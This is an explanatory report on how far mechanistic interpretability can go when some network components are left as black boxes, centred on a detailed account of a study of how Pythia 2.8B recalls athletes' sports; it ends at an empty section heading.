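# How far mechanistic interpretability can proceed while treating circuits as black boxes

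## What it means to leave part of a network unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network by identifying the algorithms its parts carry out. Training produces these algorithms by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs improve, so the algorithms exist only implicitly, in those numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

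Researchers disagree about how much of a network's program they need to recover. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends ambitious interpretability, which it defines as aiming to understand fully how neural networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a Google DeepMind team, sets out pragmatic interpretability, which settles for whatever partial understanding helps with a concrete problem.

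An earlier proposal falls somewhere between these positions. In December 2023, after failing to explain how a language model looks up which sport an athlete plays, researchers at Google DeepMind suggested explaining as much of a model as possible, concentrating on the crucial areas and leaving many other circuits as small black-boxed submodules. They cautioned that a failure on any one task should lower expectations for later ones. Their proposal raises the question of how far an explanation can go when it describes some parts only by their inputs and outputs.

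### How a transformer processes a prompt

The language models discussed here are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. "Colosseum" may well take several tokens. The model keeps a running vector at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here the one for "of", by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a competent model, "Italy" scores near the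 top.

Attention heads move information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what a head adds at position i as

Σⱼ a(i, j) · xⱼ · W_OV

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones, and the attention weights a(i, j) add up to one. The head computes those weights with a separate matrix, W_QK, which scores each pair of positions. The QK (query-key) part of a head thus determines where it looks, and the OV (output-value) part determines what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the two are completely separable, which makes heads relatively pleasant to study. In the example, a head at "of" might put most of its weight on the last token of "Colosseum" and copy across whatever part of the vector there encodes a location.

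The word "Colosseum" does not contain the word "Italy", so some part of the network must have added the location to the vector. The most likely source is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. It then adds the output back to the original vector. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of the layer as a memory, in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the input and contributes a stored vector, scaled by the strength of its response.

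That reading has not made MLP layers easy to explain. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without them and reported much less success in explaining the layers themselves. The "IOI" circuit of 2022, a well-known account of how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence, covers more than two dozen attention heads. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, it includes no attempt to explain the MLPs. So researchers were leaving MLP layers unexplained before anyone proposed doing so as a policy.

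### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input. An example could be "this name refers to something in Italy". Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, prefer a stricter definition: features are the units of representation that can't be broken down further, whether or not a person would recognise them. A circuit is a set of connected components that together compute something, usually new features from simpler ones. The MLP layers that turn "the name is Colosseum" into "located in Italy" and the head that carries the result to the word "of" would form a circuit.

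The usual explanation for why features are hard to find is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by spreading each feature over many of them. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and a network can assign a feature to each. The features then interfere with one another slightly, which does less harm when few of them are active at once. If this is right, each neuron takes part in many features, and inspecting neurons one by one reveals little. The hypothesis is widely held but contested. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that in InceptionV1, an image model that supplied much of the early evidence, the tangling of features came from ordinary architectural problems and weak tools.

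Researchers test whether a feature is present by training a probe, a simple classifier (usually linear) that tries to predict the feature from the activations. A probe on the residual stream at "Colosseum" might recover the country after layer 6 but fail at layer 1. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers. The comparison also conveys their limitation, since a probe can detect information that the rest of the network never uses.

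Researchers have to intervene on a model to show that it uses a piece of information. In patching, a researcher runs the model on a second prompt, such as "The Louvre is in the country of", saves the activation of one component, and inserts it into the run on the Colosseum prompt. If the answer flips from "Italy" to "France", that component's output carries information the answer depends on. Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do.

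Zeroing an activation may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, so the researcher measures the disruption this causes instead of what the activation normally contributes. Ferrando and colleagues also note that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, an effect known as self-repair, which can make an important component look dispensable.

### Two senses of "black box"

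The phrase "black box" most commonly refers to a whole model. Bereska and Gavves use the term "behavioural interpretability" for research that treats a model this way, varying its inputs and recording its outputs without looking inside. Lindsey (2026) also uses "black box" in this sense in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the recent shift of Anthropic's interpretability team toward nearer-term safety work. There, black-box methods rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning, while white-box methods inspect its activations.

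The 2023 proposal instead concerns a single component left unexplained inside a model whose other parts researchers have explained. Sawant and Krejčí come close to this use when they describe MLP layers as black boxes within the transformer. In this report, a *black-boxed component* is a part of a network that an explanation describes only by its inputs and outputs. Researchers have its weights and can record every activation inside it, but they leave it unexplained because they have tried and failed to understand it or because they judge that it isn't worth the effort. Its inputs and outputs are activations rather than text, and together they form its interface. Researchers still have to work out which features those activations represent, so treating a component as a black box saves only the work of explaining its inside.

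Leaving part of a network unexplained is comparable to using a library function in a program. A programmer who calls a sorting routine does not read its code. The programmer knows from the documentation that the routine returns the same list in order, which is enough to reason about the rest of the program. Nearly all software relies on code used in this way, and people still consider programmers to understand what they have written.

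Unlike a sorting routine, a block of MLP layers comes with no documentation. Researchers have to infer what it does from its behaviour and then test that inference, which may be wrong. They also have to choose the component's boundaries, whereas a programmer defines a routine's inputs and outputs. Later layers can use anything the component adds to the residual stream, including by-products. A well-written routine also rejects input it cannot handle, but a block of MLP layers returns a vector for every input, with no error message when the input falls outside the cases the researcher considered.

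### The idea stated formally

Write the model as

f(x) = D(B(U(x)))

where U is everything upstream of the closed component, B is the component, and D is everything downstream. Researchers have explained U and D. In place of B they have a specification S, a statement of what B outputs for each input in a stated range. The explanation holds on a set of inputs X to the extent that D(S(U(x))) matches f(x) there.

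In the running example, U gathers the tokens of the name at one position, B is the block of MLP layers that adds the country, and D is the head that copies the country to "of", along with the final scoring. S could then be a two-column table of landmarks and countries. A table deals in words, however, and B deals in vectors, so S needs a translation at each end. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, provide for this. In their scheme an abstraction function α turns activations into symbols, a readable rule s operates on the symbols, and a concretization function γ turns the result back into activations:

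S(v) = γ(s(α(v)))

One of their axioms, component replaceability, is very nearly the condition above. It requires that swapping a single component for its interpretation leave the model's final output unchanged with probability at least 1 − ε, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. This is easy to check by running the swapped model on test inputs, counting the mismatches, and putting a confidence interval around the error rate. If 1,000 randomly drawn landmark prompts produce no mismatch, the 95% interval of the kind they use still extends to an error rate of almost 0.4%. That uncertainty hardly matters for landmarks, but it would matter a good deal for a component whose one important effect shows up on one input in a million.

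Errors can also accumulate. Palumbo and colleagues point out that accurate descriptions of individual components do not guarantee an accurate description of the whole, and that any such guarantee becomes meaningless with enough components. Suppose an explanation contains fifty component descriptions, each wrong on 2% of inputs. If the errors never coincide, one description is wrong on every input. Leaving many circuits as black boxes therefore requires testing all their specifications together as well as individually.

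Showing that D(S(U(x))) matches f(x) is a weaker result than showing that S matches B, because D may use only a small part of B's output. For example, B may also add that the Colosseum is an amphitheatre and that it is ancient. The table of countries omits both facts but could still pass every test on prompts about countries, and the omission would show up only on other prompts, such as one about the building's age. A specification is adequate for a particular range of tasks, and X has to state that range.

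The formula doesn't specify what happens outside X. For example, the correct completion of "The Colosseum at Caesars Palace is in the country of" is the United States, because the venue is a theatre in Las Vegas. A table that uses only the name "Colosseum" returns Italy. The real component might make the same mistake, or context might change its input enough to prevent it. Tests on a list of famous monuments cannot show which happens.

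A circuit can also disagree with the full model on inputs very close to the tested ones. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used software that proves bounds on a network's outputs to certify that a circuit stays within a fixed tolerance of the full model at every point of a continuous region. They report that for circuits found by checking samples alone, even infinitesimal changes to the input broke the agreement. Their networks were image classifiers, whose pixel inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Because words cannot change this way, the finding is more a warning about sampled tests of language models than a measurement of those models.

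The other gap lies in the shape of the formula, which treats the model as a single pipe. In a transformer the residual stream carries U's output past the closed layers as well as into them. If B denotes only what those layers add, the model is really

f(x) = D(U(x) + B(U(x)))

and D can draw on either term. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a direct path from a token's initial vector to the output scores that passes through no layer at all and helps the model predict "Obama" after "Barack". Because of such paths a specification can pass for the wrong reason. If some other route already delivers "Italy", the output will match f(x) with almost any S in place, including one that returns nothing. The obvious control is to ablate B and confirm that the answer fails, though self-repair can spoil that control too.

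Researchers can redraw B to include the bypass, and Palumbo and colleagues show how to fit any arrangement of components into a single chain. This makes the box larger, and its specification must also account for everything that passes through unchanged. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raised the more general difficulty that answering a question about a model perfectly requires arguing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer. The commenter was objecting to the hope of full understanding, but the objection applies at least as strongly to an explanation that deliberately leaves some of the structure unexplained.

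## A worked example: how a language model recalls an athlete's sport

The December 2023 proposal came out of a failed attempt to explain a block of MLP layers. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how a language model gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. They found where in the model this happens and explained most of what comes before and after it, but they could not explain the step itself and gave up after six to seven person-months. The study is three years old and used a small model, but it shows in detail how researchers came to treat a component as a black box.

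"Fact Finding" examines factual recall as a way to study superposition in a real language model. There are always more facts to memorise, so training favours compressing them. "Adam Smith" shares one token with "Adam Driver" and another with "Will Smith", so neither token alone identifies the person. The model has to compute something like a logical AND ("the first name is Adam" and "the surname is Smith") before it can recall anything about him.

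### The task

The model was Pythia 2.8B, a transformer with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. It was the smallest model that Google DeepMind's team found could do the task well for many athletes. Each prompt began with a completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a line for the model to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The correct answer was always baseball, basketball or American football. The team used golf in the example to avoid biasing the model towards any of the three.

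The team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept the 1,500 for whom the model put more than half of its probability on the right sport. The unmodified model scores 100% on this set by construction. The filtered set also includes some lucky guesses. If the model picked a sport at random for 1,000 athletes it had never memorised, it would get about 333 right. The team set the threshold at 50% to exclude most of these guesses.

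Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) had already given a rough outline of the mechanism in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, covering many kinds of relation. They blocked attention from the final position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time, and measured the probability of the correct answer. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

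Geva and colleagues also examined the vector at the subject's last token. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 words it most strongly promoted were associated with the subject. In GPT-2, zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention there reduced it by less than 30%. They concluded that early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to that position at once. Information about the relation then reaches the final position, where attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that fits it.

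This account describes what the early MLP layers do but not the algorithm they use. The DeepMind team studied only three sports, hoping to explain the computation at the level of individual neurons.

### Reducing the model to the part that does the lookup

The team ended up with a much smaller model of the task. Attention layers 0 and 1 (counting from zero) combine the tokens of the athlete's name at the name's last token position. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined tokens into a vector that encodes the sport, and a linear readout converts it into one score per sport. These three stages correspond respectively to U, B and D in the formula f(x) = D(B(U(x))).

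Google DeepMind's team found the readout by working backwards from the answer. They patched one component at a time at the final position, for example from a prompt about George Brett, who played baseball, into one about Tim Duncan, who played basketball. They used path patching, which let each patch affect the output scores directly but not through later layers.

Only a small set of components mattered, including several attention heads that attended mostly to the last token of the athlete's name. These heads directly shifted the output towards the correct sport, so the vector at that token must already have encoded the sport.

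The most important head was number 20 in layer 16 (L16H20). It contributed directly to the answer, and much of the effect of the next five most important heads depended on what L16H20 had written at the name position. The team multiplied its OV matrix by the part of the output matrix that scores the words "baseball", "basketball" and "football". This produced a linear classifier for the three sports, built from the model's own weights without further training. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this classifier reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

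Applying the classifier at different layers also shows where the sport appears. The classifier does poorly on the vector before MLP layer 2, so the knowledge of who plays what must enter at that layer or later. Its accuracy is about 90% after layer 6 and barely improves after about layer 8.

The team then removed whatever the lookup did not seem to need. They deleted all the text before the name, which made little difference, so the model must look up the sport whenever it meets the name, whether or not anyone has asked about sport. They replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average, again at a small cost. Ablating attention layer 0 or 1, by contrast, ruined performance. MLP layer 1 turned out to be nearly dispensable. The accuracies show what the simplifications cost together:

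| What remains of the model | Sport read after layer 6 | Sport read after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers up to the readout, with the L16H20 classifier | about 90% | 98% |
| The same, without earlier text or attention from layer 2 on | 85% | 94% |
| The same, with MLP layer 1 fixed at its average | 81% | 90% |

For athletes with two-token names, the team could also freeze the attention patterns in layers 0 and 1. The input to MLP layer 2 is then the sum of a vector for the first name, a vector for the surname and a constant. On a filtered set of these athletes, the five MLP layers and the readout reached 86%. This figure is not comparable with the 81% in the table because it comes from a different set of names.

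The reduced model's accuracy of 86% is far above the one in three that guessing would give, but the full model gets essentially all of these athletes right. Some of the shortfall comes from stopping at layer 6. The table shows gains of eight or nine points between layers 6 and 15, which the team attributed to later MLP layers amplifying a signal that was already present. They said they could have ended the block almost anywhere from layer 4 to layer 15, with diminishing returns after about layer 5. The boundary of the component they later proposed to treat as a black box was therefore partly a matter of convenience.

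The figures also depend on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested the sports circuit and found that its accuracy fell to 0% when the rest of the model carried activations from an athlete in a different sport instead of average activations. This is a harsh test, because those activations promote a wrong answer. The paper does not treat the result as a refutation, because the DeepMind team was trying to locate the lookup, not isolate a complete circuit.

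### How later heads use the result

The readout explains which of three sports the model chooses, but not why it names a sport at all. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda examined that wider question in *Summing Up The Facts* (2023), mainly using the same Pythia model. Since a head adds up contributions from separate tokens, they could split its effect on the final scores into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

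Some heads, called subject heads, draw more than ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation. They extract the same attributes whatever the question, so one of them still promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads attend to "plays the sport of" and promote many sports, almost regardless of who the athlete is. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the final position also promote many sports.

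The model outputs the correct answer because these contributions add up. The relation boosts "tennis" and the subject boosts "NBA", but both boost "basketball". Few of the individual mechanisms could do the task alone.

Chughtai and colleagues could study how the model uses the looked-up facts without knowing how it had looked them up, which supports treating the early MLP layers as a black box. Their result also complicates the specification. If heads for sport, country and team all read from the name position on every prompt, a table that lists only sports leaves out attributes that affect the scores even on a prompt about sport. Restricting the answer to three sports hides those effects.

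Some of the stored facts may also sit outside the MLP layers. Geva and colleagues found that in about 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head mapped a token of the subject to the attribute. This seems a minor concern for the athletes, because the L16H20 classifier does poorly on names that haven't yet passed through the MLP layers. For other facts, treating the early MLP layers as the black box may leave part of the memory outside it.

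### The attempt to explain the five MLP layers

By this stage the problem looked manageable. Five MLP layers take the sum of two vectors and produce three scores. The layers have to compute something non-linear, because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but the model should not assign that sport to a "Michael Duncan".

A single neuron can compute an AND. Let m equal 1 if the first name is Michael and j equal 1 if the surname is Jordan, with both 0 otherwise. A neuron that outputs max(0, m + j − 1) is active only when both names are present. Using one neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so Google DeepMind's team considered a compressed version, called single-step detokenization, in which each neuron responds to many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. The correct facts about an athlete add up across these neurons, while the errors mostly cancel out.

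If the hypothesis is right that every neuron reads the name tokens directly and writes facts directly, none of the five MLP layers should depend on another's output. For each pair of layers, the team replaced the signal from the earlier to the later with its average. Performance dropped significantly, most of all for paths out of layer 2. This result is not quite conclusive, because even if layer 2 only applied some fixed change to its input, such as doubling the surname's vector, later layers would have adapted to the change during training, and removing it would also hurt performance.

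The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons serve every fact about a person. The team collected nine facts that the model had memorised about Michael Jordan, including his draft year, his shirt number and his part in *Space Jam*. They ablated the neurons one by one and recorded how much each mattered for each fact. Mostly different neurons mattered for different facts. The neurons' effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his draft and the year he played at the Olympics. An account of how the layers look up a sport might therefore not carry over even to another fact about the same person, though the athlete experiments cannot settle this.

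A more elaborate test asked whether the neurons that feed the readout compute the AND themselves. For each neuron the team calculated what they called the non-linear excess:

E(Michael, Jordan) − E(other, Jordan) − E(Michael, other) + E(other, other)

Here E is the neuron's average activation, and "other" ranges over roughly 100 first names or surnames from the dataset. A neuron that only adds evidence from the two tokens scores 0. A perfect AND scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and an OR scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

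The team measured this excess just before and just after each neuron's non-linear function. If the excess appears only afterwards, the neuron has computed the AND, but if it is already there beforehand, an earlier neuron computed the AND and this one is passing it along. They weighted each neuron's increase in the excess by the strength of its direct connection to L16H20, added up the results, and compared the sum with the total excess that reached the readout.

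If detokenization happened in a single step, the ratio should be close to 1, but the median was about 0.23. The team called this strong evidence of an intermediate step, but warned that the experiment relies on differences of differences of differences and on many subjective choices, such as counting only neurons whose excess increased and treating negative excess before the non-linear function as zero. Attempts to allow for this did not bring the ratio anywhere near 1.

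### Scrambling the name first

The next hypothesis gave the intermediate step a purpose. Suppose a neuron fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t, and suppose its input is still the plain sum of two name vectors. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then

w·Michael + w·Jordan > t and w·Tim + w·Duncan > t

where w is the neuron's list of input weights. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

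(w·Michael + w·Duncan) + (w·Tim + w·Jordan) > 2t

so the neuron must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, or for both. A neuron that recognises basketball players from summed name tokens will always make mistakes of this kind.

Early layers could convert each full name into a vector nearly perpendicular to that of every other name, even names that share a token, much as a hash function turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. Later layers could then match each vector with a sport. The team called this idea "hash and lookup".

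The researchers did find scrambling. For pairs of athletes, they compared the midpoint of an MLP layer's outputs on the two real names with the midpoint after swapping the surnames. The midpoints coincide if the layer treats first name and surname additively. In most of the layers, the gap between them was 60% to 70% of the gap for arbitrary unfamiliar names. Some gap is inevitable because MLP layers are non-linear, but it was only 20% to 40% for layers with randomly shuffled weights. Training had apparently made these layers scramble names more than an arbitrary layer would.

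In the strong form of the hypothesis, though, the early layers only scramble. Their output would then contain no pattern common to basketball players, so a probe could not predict the sport of an athlete outside its training data. The team trained probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this with ten random splits. If the strong form were true, accuracy should have stayed at the level of the raw name tokens through the scrambling layers and then jumped when the lookup began.

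Accuracy from the raw tokens was already about 50%, against 33% for guessing, as expected given that some surnames belong to a single famous athlete. Accuracy kept rising through layers 2 to 4, so those layers were already adding information about sport, in a form that athletes of the same sport share. The improvement between layers 4 and 5 was larger, so the layers may specialise to some extent, but the team found no clean division between scrambling and lookup.

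The layers, even MLP layer 1, also produced larger outputs for known names than for unfamiliar combinations of the same tokens. A layer that only scrambled its inputs would not produce this difference.

A weaker claim survived, that early layers scramble names and also store some facts, and the team found it very hard to refute. One experiment shows why. The team took each athlete's vector, removed everything that could be built from the vectors of the roughly 1,500 others, and fed the remainder to a neuron that responds to baseball players. The neuron still did better than chance, which seemed to prove that it had learned individual names. The team later realised that the same would happen if every baseball player's vector were one shared "baseball" direction plus noise, because a noisy sample does not fully capture the shared direction.

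That neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, was the clearest structure they found. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its role is to amplify a baseball signal that is already present, but it kept most of its accuracy when the team removed the relevant directions from its input weights. On Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links". The block was therefore partly interpretable, but partly understanding one neuron is far from knowing the block's algorithm.

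### The specification they settled for

Nanda and colleagues proposed treating the early MLP layers as producing a "multi-token embedding". A transformer looks up its initial token vectors in a stored table, so there is no computation to explain at that step. Under the proposal, the early layers play the table's role for an entity whose name spans several tokens, such as "Queen Elizabeth II". The resulting vector contains the entity's attributes as linear components, so one projection recovers the sport, another the team, and so on.

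This specification is rather thin because it describes the format of the output but not its contents. To learn the contents, a researcher has to run the model on each name of interest and read off the attributes, which is possible only for attributes for which someone has found a direction. For 1,500 athletes and one attribute, this is easy and produces a usable table.

The team gave several reasons for thinking little is lost by stopping there. Pure memorisation offers no general rule to discover, so they doubted that the layers contained much more interpretable structure, though they said they could not rule it out. Later work has reopened the question. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports single early neurons in another model that control recall of particular entities. The team also expected most of the computation that matters for alignment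 to take place in middle and late layers, which use the looked-up facts and don't depend on how the model found them.

Their most specific reason was that if the vector at an athlete's name depends almost entirely on the name, the early layers have no access to the rest of the prompt and can hardly be doing anything there except adding facts. The experiment with bare names supports this for sport. A broader test on ordinary text gave weaker support. The team kept only the last few tokens of each text and measured how similar the activations were to those for the full text. Even at layer 0, the similarity was often below 0.95, where 1 would mean no change in direction. Activations at punctuation and words such as "of" and "and" depended most on distant text, while those at names presumably depended less. So the argument holds approximately for athletes, but it may not hold for every token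 that passes through these layers.

MLP layer 1 illustrates how a narrow test can miss a function. Replacing its output with an average lowered accuracy by only about four points, and the team left it out of the reduced model. They later found signs that it helps the extracting heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and so whether there is a sport to extract. The test could hardly reveal this role because it included only athletes.

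Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only one type of fact, and they expected more complex recall, such as answering questions that chain several facts together, to work differently. Other model families may also store facts in different places. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that Qwen-based models hold factual associations more in attention than in MLP layers. Within Pythia, the team had 1,500 facts to explain five layers of about 10,000 neurons each, and they thought the model had memorised more than 50,000 facts. With so little data per neuron, many different accounts of these layers would fit equally well, and a neuron that seems to play no role in recalling facts about athletes may store facts about another subject, such as rivers.

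They may also have failed partly because of the tools of the time. They did most of the work before sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more readable features, were widely used, and they said they would probably try them if they started again. They did not expect sparse autoencoders to solve the problem, because a better list of features still would not explain how the neurons compute them. In a later review, Nanda described the results as fairly negative but counted the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusts most.

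The most important caveat for black-boxing is in a footnote, where the team conceded that without understanding the mechanism, it might be hard to verify that they had found all the facts the MLP layers inject. They replied that one can measure "loss recovered" by replacing the layers' real output with only the known facts, running the model on representative text, and checking how much of its predictive performance returns. A large shortfall would show that something is missing, but a small one is harder to interpret. Loss is an average over the text, so a fact that matters on very few prompts barely affects it.

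## Choosing which components to leave as black boxes

Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind spent months trying to explain the early MLP layers before deciding to treat them as a black box. A researcher facing a new component would rather know beforehand whether the attempt is worthwhile. An earlier failure is a poor guide, because it may only reflect the tools of the time. The team's reasons for stopping are more useful, and suggest checking whether the component has structure to find, whether its inputs are few enough to list, whether its interface is readable, and whether the question at hand depends on what happens inside it. A component can do well on some of these checks and badly on others.

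### Structure worth finding

A Google DeepMind team argued that, for some tasks, a network has nothing inside to interpret. They defined a pure memorisation task as one in which earlier examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in guessing Donovan Mitchell's team.

They illustrated the idea with red and blue points scattered on a plane. If the colours form a checkerboard of nine clusters, a network can work out which cluster a point belongs to and then give that cluster's colour. "Belongs to cluster 4" is a meaningful intermediate state that a researcher might find in the activations. If the colours were random, no such state would help, and the network would have to store the colour of every point.

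The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of feature. A macrofeature, such as "belongs to cluster 4", describes many inputs. A microfeature, such as "is LeBron James", picks out one input or a few closely related ones. On any finite list of inputs, a researcher can describe a neuron exactly as a weighted sum of microfeatures, for example

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

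where each weight is the neuron's activation on that input. This is simply a lookup table for the neuron.

In a network that generalises, some of these tables can be replaced by a more useful description. For example, a neuron in an image classifier might have high entries only for images with a vertical edge on the left, and "vertical edge on the left" then describes it better than the table does. In pure memorisation, no macrofeature available to the network is relevant to the answer, because a relevant one would help with new examples and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. The network may still represent irrelevant macrofeatures, such as "first name is George", but these don't explain how it finds the sport. The team concluded that the table is the only interpretation available for pure memorisation.

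A counting argument gives the minimum size of that table. If the three sports are equally likely, there are 3¹⁵⁰⁰ ways to assign them to 1,500 athletes. Picking out one assignment takes

log₂(3¹⁵⁰⁰) = 1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,500 × 1.585 ≈ 2,377 bits

which is just under 300 bytes. The figure is the same for a table, a network or a written explanation, because each has to distinguish the actual assignment from all the others.

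Any regularity in the data would reduce it. Names offer some clues, since a probe on the raw name tokens was right about 50% of the time. Suppose a rule guessed correctly for half the athletes and its errors were split evenly between the other two sports. The remaining uncertainty would be 1.5 bits per athlete, or 2,250 bits in total. The rule would save at most 127 bits, minus the bits needed to state the rule.

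Many tasks are more regular than this. DeepMind's team called them "memorisation with rules of thumb" and gave English plurals as an example. Adding "s" works for most nouns, but a speaker has to memorise "children". For these tasks, researchers could look for the rule and black-box only the exceptions.

This argument rules out meaningful groupings between the name and the sport, but it doesn't rule out all structure. The 2,377 bits measure what the component has to output, not how it produces that output. The five MLP layers contain roughly 260 million weights, enough for many different implementations, including some that are easy to understand. A network with one neuron per athlete would need just as long a table, but anyone could read it, and the single-entity neurons that Yona and colleagues reported are close to this arrangement. The neurons in these layers might also act as many weak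 classifiers whose outputs add up. The team raised this possibility themselves but doubted that confirming it would be of much practical use.

They also trained small networks, with one or two MLP layers, to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. They knew the labels followed no rule, and they could generate as much data as they liked. They found these networks no easier to interpret than Pythia, and left the experiments out of their write-up because the results were uniformly negative. This makes it less likely that a shortage of data was the only obstacle to interpreting Pythia.

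A harder problem is that the argument is about tasks, but researchers have to decide about a particular network. Two-digit addition has a simple rule, but a network could still store all 8,100 sums. A task can also look like memorisation because nobody has noticed the rule. Researchers can check for an unnoticed rule by fitting a predictor to some of the table's entries and testing it on the rest. If the predictor fails, the table may still follow a rule that the predictor can't express.

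### A list of inputs short enough to write out

Researchers can replace a component with a table only if they can fill the table in. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token names and 125 trillion three-token names. At a thousand runs per second, covering all the two-token names would take about a month and all the three-token names about 4,000 years, while covering only the names of the 1,500 athletes would take 1.5 seconds.

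In principle, a whole language model is a lookup table from texts to next tokens, but the table is far too large for that description to be useful. The names of known entities form a much smaller set, and the DeepMind team relied on this difference.

But researchers compile this set themselves, without a list of everything the model has memorised. Each entry also corresponds to a string of tokens rather than a person, and several well-known people are called Michael Jordan. The team guessed that the model either ignores the less famous ones or produces a blend that later layers resolve using context. A table with one row per person cannot represent such a blend. The layers also produce an output for each of the other pairs, nearly all of which name nobody. The table needs at least a default row for these, which researchers can only estimate by sampling.

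A component that computes a rule can also look like a lookup table if its inputs are few enough to list. Google DeepMind's team pointed out that anyone can restrict a classifier of handwritten digits to the 70,000 images of the standard MNIST dataset. On those images the classifier is exactly equivalent to a table with 70,000 rows, but the table is useless for a new image. Being able to list the inputs is therefore no evidence that a component works by lookup. To be a complete specification, a table must cover the inputs that will come up later. A table of 8,100 sums does so for two-digit addition, even if the network computes the sums by a rule.

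### A narrow, readable interface

The athlete lookup seemed to have an unusually simple interface, with the summed name vectors as input and one vector at a single token position as output. A researcher who replaces the layers with a table therefore knows where to insert the table's output.

Some of this simplicity comes from the method of measurement. The linear classifier for sport reduces a vector of 2,560 numbers to three scores, but later layers still receive all 2,560 numbers. An interface is narrow only if the rest of the network makes little use of the information the classifier discards.

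Later layers may also read from the component before it has finished. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined this in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts that each model got right. For each prompt, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they found the earliest layer whose vector at the name could be copied unchanged into all later layers at that position and still give the correct answer, here "German". On average, this was about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen.

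The component's output seems to leave at that layer. To test whether information also leaves elsewhere, they kept the finished vector in the later layers but replaced the earlier layers' activations at the name with those for another person, such as Bill Gates instead of Merkel. LLaMA then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of the facts, and Qwen for 56%. In these cases the finished vector was not enough, apparently because attention heads in earlier layers had carried information about the original person to other positions.

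The percentages probably overstate the problem. Gates's activations push the model towards "English", so some failures may come from that wrong signal rather than the loss of the right one. Hochman and colleagues also tried inserting the finished vector into every layer, which avoids the wrong signal. The models still failed on 37% and 63% of the facts, but early layers never normally receive such a vector, so this test is also distorted. Together, the two tests make it doubtful that a single vector at a single layer can replace the lookup in general.

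The boundary may also leave out part of the lookup. For about 80% of the facts in each model, Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, finishing on average at about layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. They could not tell whether the models use this second set for the lookup in ordinary runs. If they do, a black box drawn around the early layers must either be widened to include the second set or be specified as only one of the model's sources for the fact.

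### The question the explanation has to answer

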